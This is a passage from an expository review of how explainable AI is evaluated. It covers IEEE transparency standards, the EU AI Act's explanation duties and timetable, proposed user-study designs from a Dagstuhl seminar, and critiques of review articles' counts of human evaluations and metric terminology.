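The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has come closer to a test that systems can pass or fail. Its standard 7001-2021, published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022), sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems, including robots, chatbots and medical diagnosis software. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by people involved in drafting the standard, describes a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

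For a robot's users, a manual meets level 1 and an interactive visualisation meets level 2. Levels 3 and 4 require the robot to answer "why" and "what if" questions. For accident investigators, level 1 requires a recording device, and level 4 requires a record of the reasons for high-level decisions. At each level, an assessor checks only whether the required property is present.

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a suitable manual could pass. The drafters thought it misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for each group. The test also does little to separate good explanations from bad ones. The standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest and meaningful, but the drafters describe no score for either quality. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, heatmaps that were only 55% correct would have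 passed a check for the presence of a heatmap, yet they left people barely better than chance at predicting the AI.

IEEE 2894-2024 deals specifically with explainable AI. IEEE (2024) describes it as a guide to types of explanation, where to use them and how to evaluate their performance. Like IEEE's other guides, it suggests options rather than imposing requirements, so developers cannot pass or fail it.

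A third, more ambitious project, P2976, is IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It is meant to define the requirements a system must meet to be "recognized as explainable", either partially or fully, and is still in development. According to IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), an earlier authorisation for the project, the working group expected a draft to be ready for a vote in January 2024. IEEE instead approved a new authorisation under the present title in November 2025.

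### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act uses "transparency" for several duties, only some of which involve explaining a decision. The European Union changed the timetable in July 2026 with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain individual decisions based on certain high-risk systems (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
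| Mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market on 2 August 2026 (Article 50) | 2 December 2026 |
| Make high-risk systems clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output (Article 13) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) lists the first duty among those now in force, along with obligations for systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. A chatbot can meet the first duty by identifying itself as AI, without explaining any of its answers.

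Article 86 is the most important article for a refused loan applicant. Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Prighter's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing and market surveillance* reproduces the article, which covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that a model scored the application at 90, that the bank refuses anyone above 80, and that debt and low income were the main reasons. The article does not prescribe an explanation method such as SHAP or a test of whether the reasons are faithful to the model.

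The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but an applicant who relies on it in December 2026 could face two objections. The rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in service before that date, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption would let a bank keep using an older credit model without owing explanations under the Act. Public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to comply.

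Harmonised standards could make some of these duties more precise. Companies that follow these European standards are presumed to comply with the law. No harmonised standard for testing explanations seems to exist yet. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* cites delays to harmonised standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Even a finished standard would support the requirements for high-risk systems, such as Article 13, rather than the right in Article 86. A bank therefore has a deadline for being able to explain decisions but no official way to check its explanations.

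### Study designs from Dagstuhl

Researchers have tried to agree on how to run experiments. In spring 2025, a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, brought together specialists in AI and human-computer interaction. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report three experimental designs that other researchers could reuse.

The most detailed one concerns intensive care. One bed is free, and a nurse has to choose which patient gets it:

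| Part of the study | What the design fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Healthcare professionals, preferably nurses | How many |
| Task | Choose a patient alone, see the AI's ranking, then choose again | Number of decisions; the list has five patients in one passage and ten in another |
| Groups | AI advice only, advice with a counterfactual, or advice with a contrastive feature attribution | Which algorithm produces each explanation |
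| AI | Right in 80% of cases | The model and the patient data |
| Performance | Whether the nurse picks the right patient, and how far the chosen patient is from the top of the correct ranking | How large an improvement would matter |
| Understanding | An optional test in which nurses predict the AI's ranking | Number of test cases |
| Opinions | Trust, satisfaction and perceived understanding | Exact questions |

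This design would avoid the pooled analyses' problem of experiments with different comparison groups. Nurses' first choices show how they perform without AI, the AI's accuracy is known, and one group receives advice without explanations. The same study can measure the benefit of explained advice, what the explanation adds, and human-AI synergy.

Two studies could follow the design and still differ greatly in how precisely they measure overreliance, because the design leaves some choices open. If each nurse makes 20 decisions, the AI will be wrong in only four of them, so a group of 30 nurses would provide 120 chances to observe overreliance, compared with 480 cases of correct advice.

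A second design tests whether explanations help medical experts correct an image classifier that sorts tumours into five types. Experts see 20 images, and the AI is wrong on about three. One group works without explanations, and each of the other groups gets a different type of explanation. The researchers then retrain the classifier on the experts' corrections and measure whether it has improved. Stumpf and colleagues leave open whether to tell participants the AI's real accuracy or a set figure such as 95%. On these 20 images, the real figure would be 85%, so the choice could affect how readily experts overrule the AI.

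The third design tests whether explanations help people judge the fairness of a hiring system. It treats job applicants, hiring managers, watchdogs such as trade unions, and job-centre staff as separate groups. Online participants could stand in for applicants, but would be poor substitutes for hiring managers. The design calls for six interfaces, which combine three types of explanation with two versions of a second factor, but it does not name that factor. It also relies mainly on questionnaires, which are weak evidence of whether people can detect unfairness. Planting a known bias in some versions of the system would test this better.

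All three designs are plans with no results yet. They are closer to worked examples than to a protocol that two laboratories could follow and expect to get comparable data.

### Can one standard cover every explanation?

The main argument for a general standard is that it would make studies comparable. At the seminar, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented early results from a review of 160 publications, which proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University added that researchers have rarely tried to replicate studies in the field. If one team measures trust in SHAP and another measures accuracy with counterfactuals, a developer cannot tell which method is better. Shared software has not solved this, because researchers still choose their own settings.

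The case against a common standard is that a good explanation depends on who needs it and why. Phillips and colleagues wrote that "one-size-fits-all explanations do not exist", and the ISO/IEC draft also states that the right approach depends on context and stakeholders. IEEE 7001's drafters found it hard to decide what to require when they did not know what people would use the information for. The relevant measures change with the purpose as well. Stumpf and colleagues consider reliance central to decision support but irrelevant to an audit, where faithfulness and coverage of many cases matter more.

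These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because researchers need a common procedure to compare methods, while differences between users and tasks are mainly a reason not to set a common pass mark. Researchers could use the intensive-care study design to test which of any two explanation methods helps nurses more, without assuming that the same method would help loan officers.

A general standard could also exclude explanations that are bad for almost any purpose. For example, it could require the randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues, which detects heatmaps that do not depend on what the model learned. This requirement would set a minimum without ranking the methods that pass.

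Stricter requirements would probably have to be specific to each use. IEEE 7001 was intended to become an "umbrella" standard, with separate versions for fields such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles. A version for lending could require, for example, that applicants be able to name the main reason for a refusal after reading the explanation. Experiments with applicants would still be needed to decide what success rate to require.

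## How review articles describe the field

Review articles often call for common standards, and many describe human-centred design as a growing trend. The weight these statements deserve depends on how the reviewers chose their papers and whether they used counts to support them.

### How reviewers find papers

In narrative reviews, such as Miller's on how people explain things to each other, authors choose the literature they consider important and organise it into an argument. This approach suits questions that cross disciplines, where the right search terms are hard to know in advance. But readers cannot see which papers the authors left out, so narrative reviews are a poor guide to how common a practice is.

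In a systematic review, the authors fix the databases, search terms and reasons for exclusion, and report them. Many follow PRISMA, a guideline for reporting how many papers the reviewers dropped at each step and why. For their review of healthcare studies, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had four screeners judge papers and discuss disagreements until their agreement exceeded 0.8 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

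kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If screeners agree on 95% of papers and would agree on 75% by chance, kappa is (0.95 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.8. One screener then judged the remaining papers alone. This stage removed 6,880 papers and left 1,346 to read in full, and 82 reached the final review.

Search terms can miss most of the relevant work. Dembinsky and colleagues found their 362 sources on automatic metrics by three routes:

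| Route | Papers read in full | Papers included |
|---|---|---|
| Database search | 160 | 6 |
| Manual search and recommendations | 65 | 39 |
| Following references | 628 | 317 |

The database search was mainly for finding earlier reviews, so its low yield is partly deliberate. It was designed this way because researchers have no shared vocabulary for describing metrics and usually introduce them in papers about new explanation methods.

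Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts from three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The questions concern what a paper claims, such as whether it reports a user study, not whether the work is sound.

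To check the model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 88%. This agreement is weak support for any single count, because the 25 checks are spread across all 20 questions and the 88% is not corrected for chance. If 11% of papers contain a user study, a program that always answered "no" when asked whether a paper contains one would be right 89% of the time.

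### Trends that reviewers count and trends they recommend

Reviews contain little evidence on whether research into explanations that require less computation is growing. *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), which covers literature from 2015 to 2024, says SHAP requires a lot of computation, especially for models with many features. It reports no measurements of its own to support this, and the claim is too general, since TreeSHAP takes a fraction of a second for many tree-based models. None of the 20 questions that Moshkovitz and colleagues put to their language model is about the amount of computation required. Dembinsky and colleagues compare 30 earlier reviews, none of which lists efficiency by name among the qualities of a good explanation, although one includes a "stress" test of running time.

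Human-centred design is better documented. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, counted papers with user studies by year and found 6 from 2018, 19 from 2019, 46 from 2020 and 84 from 2021. The number of such papers rose each year, but the whole field was also growing, so the counts do not show that researchers had become more likely to test explanations on people.

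In conference data from Moshkovitz and colleagues, which cover a later period, the share of papers claiming a user study changed little from one year to the next at NeurIPS (11.4% to 11.1%) and ICLR (10.9% to 11.0%), and fell at ICML (10.5% to 8.6%). Machine-learning researchers were apparently not moving towards human testing in those years, though one year is a short interval and the ICML figures come from small numbers of papers.

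Several reviews cover only research that involves users. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, analysed 97 papers from the preceding five years that included human evaluations. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, searched eight databases and selected 100 articles. They describe a "growing emphasis" on evaluating whether explanations work, and group measures of explainability into six user-centred dimensions. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) examines design trends in the screens and dialogues that present explanations. These reviews can show how researchers design and test explanations for users, but not whether such work is becoming a larger share of the field, because they exclude the rest of it.

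Reviewers mostly report that the field lacks common standards and recommend ways to address this. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) found that validation, standardisation and documentation were lacking, and that user studies often did not evaluate the explanation itself. It proposes combining existing evaluation frameworks and developing validated questionnaires. It also separates design goals by audience. Goals for people new to AI include responsible use and acceptance, while those for data experts centre on performance. *From Black Box to Glass Box* includes evaluation standards in a proposed roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which is not a forecast from data.

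*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends that researchers state clearly what task participants did, why they did it, and who they were. It argues that this can resolve some apparent contradictions between studies. For example, if explanations help in one experiment and increase overreliance in another, the two experiments may have involved different tasks and participants.

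Agreement between reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers read and cite each other. For instance, Stefanowski describes explanation methods as "highly sensitive to arbitrary design choices" and attributes the point to an earlier paper. The same words appear in the paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, so the two statements represent a single judgement.

### Why counts of human testing differ

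Estimates of the share of explainable AI papers that test explanations on people range from under 1% to about 20%. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, after working with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic publications. According to their summary of an earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023), one in five papers tested its method with users, and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few hand-picked examples.

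| Count | Papers counted | How the researchers identified human tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | About 300 from leading AI conferences | Systematic review | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 in Scopus | Phrases in titles and abstracts, then reading | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues, main count | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | Language model | 11% |
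| Moshkovitz and colleagues, extra check | Papers from CVPR 2025 (computer vision) | Language model | 19% |
| | Papers from ACL 2025 (language processing) | Language model | 20% |

The 0.7% figure depends heavily on a keyword filter. Of the 18,254 papers, Suh and colleagues read only the 253 whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human feedback" or "user interview". They set aside 16 as off topic and found a human evaluation in 128 of the other 237. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives 0.7%, which counts all 18,001 unread papers as having no human evaluation.

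That assumption is unsafe because the filter omits "user study", the most common name for such research. It looks for "human" or "user" followed closely by a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation" or "interview", so an abstract that mentions only "a user study with 40 participants" would not match. Many authors also describe their experiment only in the body of the paper.

Other reviews confirm that the filter missed many papers with user studies. Peters and Carman found 220 published by July 2022, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 in healthcare alone, almost two-thirds of Suh and colleagues' total for all subjects. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, the share with user studies would be at least 3.3%, nearly five times the published figure.

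The broad denominator also lowers the figure. The search accepts any English paper, apart from reviews, with "XAI" or a phrase such as "interpretable machine learning" in its title or abstract. That includes, for example, a hydrologist's paper that uses SHAP to study what causes floods. Suh and colleagues accept that some scientific uses need no wider test with people, but they assume, without counting them, that these are a small minority.

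Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where she works, that the team had expected 30% or 40% of papers to have human tests. She and her colleagues argue that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the figure would be only 7%. This is a fair defence of their broader point, but it also allows for the possibility that the true figure is close to the 11% from the machine-learning conferences, which would make the headline figure badly misleading as an estimate.

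The 11% figure is probably too low for explainability research as a whole, because Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they say user studies are more common. Differences between conferences might also explain why Nauta and colleagues found nearly twice that share. The CVPR and ACL results are close to Nauta's but imprecise. The team reports identifying 79 relevant papers at CVPR and 108 at ACL, yet the published fractions imply totals of only about 26 and 56, with five user studies at CVPR and 11 at ACL. Five out of 26 is compatible with a true share from about 8% to 38%.

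Suh and colleagues also found that 109 of the 237 papers with a matching phrase (46%) contained no human evaluation, which they present as a failure to test claims about people. Some of those papers did make untested claims, for example that a method was explainable by design and needed no experiment. Others used human data for training or compared explanations with human labels. A phrase like "human feedback" can describe how developers trained a model, so it does not always imply that a method was tested with people.

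In all of these counts, most papers do not test explanations on people. Far more claim to test faithfulness (56% of the 617 conference papers).

### The quality of the user studies

A user study does not always produce useful evidence. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues confirmed as including one, 13 did not say how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Some used two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found something explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously bad one, such as a text full of grammatical errors.

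Pičulin and colleagues report similar faults in their larger set of studies. Most fell short in reproducibility, discussing their limitations, or comparing the explanation with a baseline or placebo. Most also did little to reflect real users and conditions of use.

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model's reasons. An example for a loan model is "The application was refused because its risk score was too high." Suppose people judge 60% of cases correctly with advice alone, 66% with advice and a placebo, and 67% with advice and a real explanation. A study without the placebo group would attribute the seven-point gain to the explanation's content, although the placebo alone produces six of those points. This risk is realistic, since explanations in the loan experiment by He and colleagues made people follow the AI more, whether it was right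 or wrong.

Small samples are a particular problem in medicine, where participants are expensive. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) cites a review in which studies had 8.3 participants on average and 21 at most. If four of eight doctors say a heatmap helps them, the share among all such doctors could plausibly be between 22% and 78%. Wagner and Schlippe found two larger studies, with 60 and 77 participants, and aimed for at least 30 medical professionals in their own.

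Peters and Carman criticise researchers for not justifying their sample sizes and for generalising too broadly. Researchers could justify a sample size by deciding the smallest difference that matters and calculating how many participants they need to detect it. Even a large sample does not make the conclusions general if all the participants come from one population. Dembinsky and colleagues cite later work by Peters and Carman as finding that people from different cultures rate the same explanation differently. A bank that tests its refusal letters on students in one country may therefore learn little about how applicants elsewhere will read them.

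Pičulin and colleagues want higher standards for user studies, more recognition for good ones and less reliance on automatic scores. Even with more user studies, however, researchers would still need automatic tests of faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people cannot judge it by inspection.

### One quality, several names

Reviewers who sort automatic metrics often disagree about what to call them. Dembinsky and colleagues compared the vocabularies of earlier reviews and toolkits before settling on their own seven terms. The table shows five of them:

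| Their term | Names that others use for much the same quality |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Correctness, faithfulness, soundness, truthfulness |
| Parsimony | Compactness, complexity, simplicity |
| Plausibility | Coherence, localisation, comprehensibility |
| Continuity | Stability, robustness |
| Efficiency | Algorithmic complexity, scalability, stress |

Words with two meanings can cause worse problems than synonyms, which make papers harder to find. In the Quantus library, "complexity" refers to how many features an explanation uses, while other authors use "algorithmic complexity" for running time. A slow method whose explanations use only one feature has low complexity in the Quantus sense but high algorithmic complexity.

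"Consistency" is just as ambiguous. Dembinsky and colleagues call a method consistent if it gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same model and input. Several other frameworks also require similar explanations from different models trained on the same data. SHAP could meet the first definition and still fail this wider test. In the heart-attack study by Salih and colleagues, for example, its rankings differed between models. Dembinsky and colleagues reject the wider test because two models can reach the same output for different reasons, in which case faithful explanations should differ.

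Review articles also differ in which qualities of an explanation they include and which they treat as separate. Some separate correctness from completeness, so a heatmap that marks one of two important regions is correct but incomplete. Dembinsky and colleagues merge the two because, they argue, leaving out a key region misrepresents the model. Nauta and colleagues list 12 properties, including how much a user can control the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude user control because they consider it a matter of presentation.

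The 30 earlier reviews report from 6 to 86 metrics each, partly because some cover a single field or type of explanation, and partly because some group similar metrics while others list each variant. A higher count therefore does not show that a review is more thorough, or that researchers had invented more metrics since the previous reviews.

### Foundations before new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue from their count of 617 papers that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what they should achieve. Of these papers, 77% mainly proposed a new method. Only 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability, even though about 20% emphasised theory. Rudin, a co-author, made the best-known case for readable models, but this paper's argument does not require abandoning post-hoc explanations.

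The argument is that without a definition of what an explanation is for, researchers cannot say which properties it needs. Without agreed properties, they cannot design a convincing test, and without such a test, they cannot tell whether a new method improves on an old one. The lack of definitions also leaves users with settings they cannot interpret. LIME, for example, requires users to choose how far its altered cases may lie from the case being explained, but it is unclear what aspect of the explanation that distance should control.

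Finally, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to specify who may change what in response to an explanation, because even a correct explanation may not help someone act. A correct heatmap may highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist had already seen, and reveal nothing about risk factors or the next step. A developer who learns that a model relies on postcodes can retrain it, but a loan officer with the same information usually cannot.

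They also propose a way to use automatic metrics without assuming that stability or brevity is always good. Researchers would choose a task, such as spotting a model's mistakes, and measure whether explanations that score better on a metric help people do it. If they do, the metric can replace human participants in later, cheaper tests of that task. The weak and sometimes negative relationships that Kares and colleagues found show why this validation matters.

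The paper ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers:

| Criterion | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | A counterfactual defined as the smallest feasible change that alters the output | "Human-understandable concepts", with no account of what a concept is |
| Falsifiable claims | An experiment that could prove the claim wrong, such as randomising the model's weights | A claim that follows from the authors' own axioms, without evidence |
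| Faithfulness | Several tests that match the stated aim | A convincing picture |
| Application | A specific use, such as advice for refused applicants | "Helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | A test with intended users in the real setting, or a metric validated for that task | Synthetic metrics only |

Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a single paper may not meet all five criteria, but cite earlier work that meets each one. They offer no evidence that papers that score higher produce more useful explanations. They treat the amount of computation required as a property that matters for some purposes, such as interactive debugging, rather than as a criterion.

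In the blog post *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas, one of the paper's authors, writes that very few papers think about applications, evaluations or definitions. The published figures support the point about definitions, but 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness and 76% claimed a concrete practical benefit. Those claims may be weak, but the language model did not assess their quality. The 77% figure for papers proposing new methods is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since papers in other areas of machine learning may do so just as often.

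Moshkovitz and colleagues answer several objections. One is that many existing methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them and try others rather than waste effort building theory around them. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about current ones. Another objection is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now, while foundations may take years. They reply that principles will save more effort in the long run, which is plausible but still a prediction. They do not ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research that studies the inside of models for scientific understanding.

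The hardest objection is that explainability might develop as deep learning did, with working methods arriving long before the theory to explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond that deep learning had a clear signal of progress in the increasing accuracy of its predictions, and that explainability has no equivalent.

This reply is convincing for usefulness to people, where researchers still disagree about what to measure, but less so for computational efficiency. Researchers who estimate Shapley values can compare their estimates with exact values and count model calls, and by these measures LeverageSHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG are successive improvements. These methods advanced quickly because they had a precise target, which fits the case for definitions.
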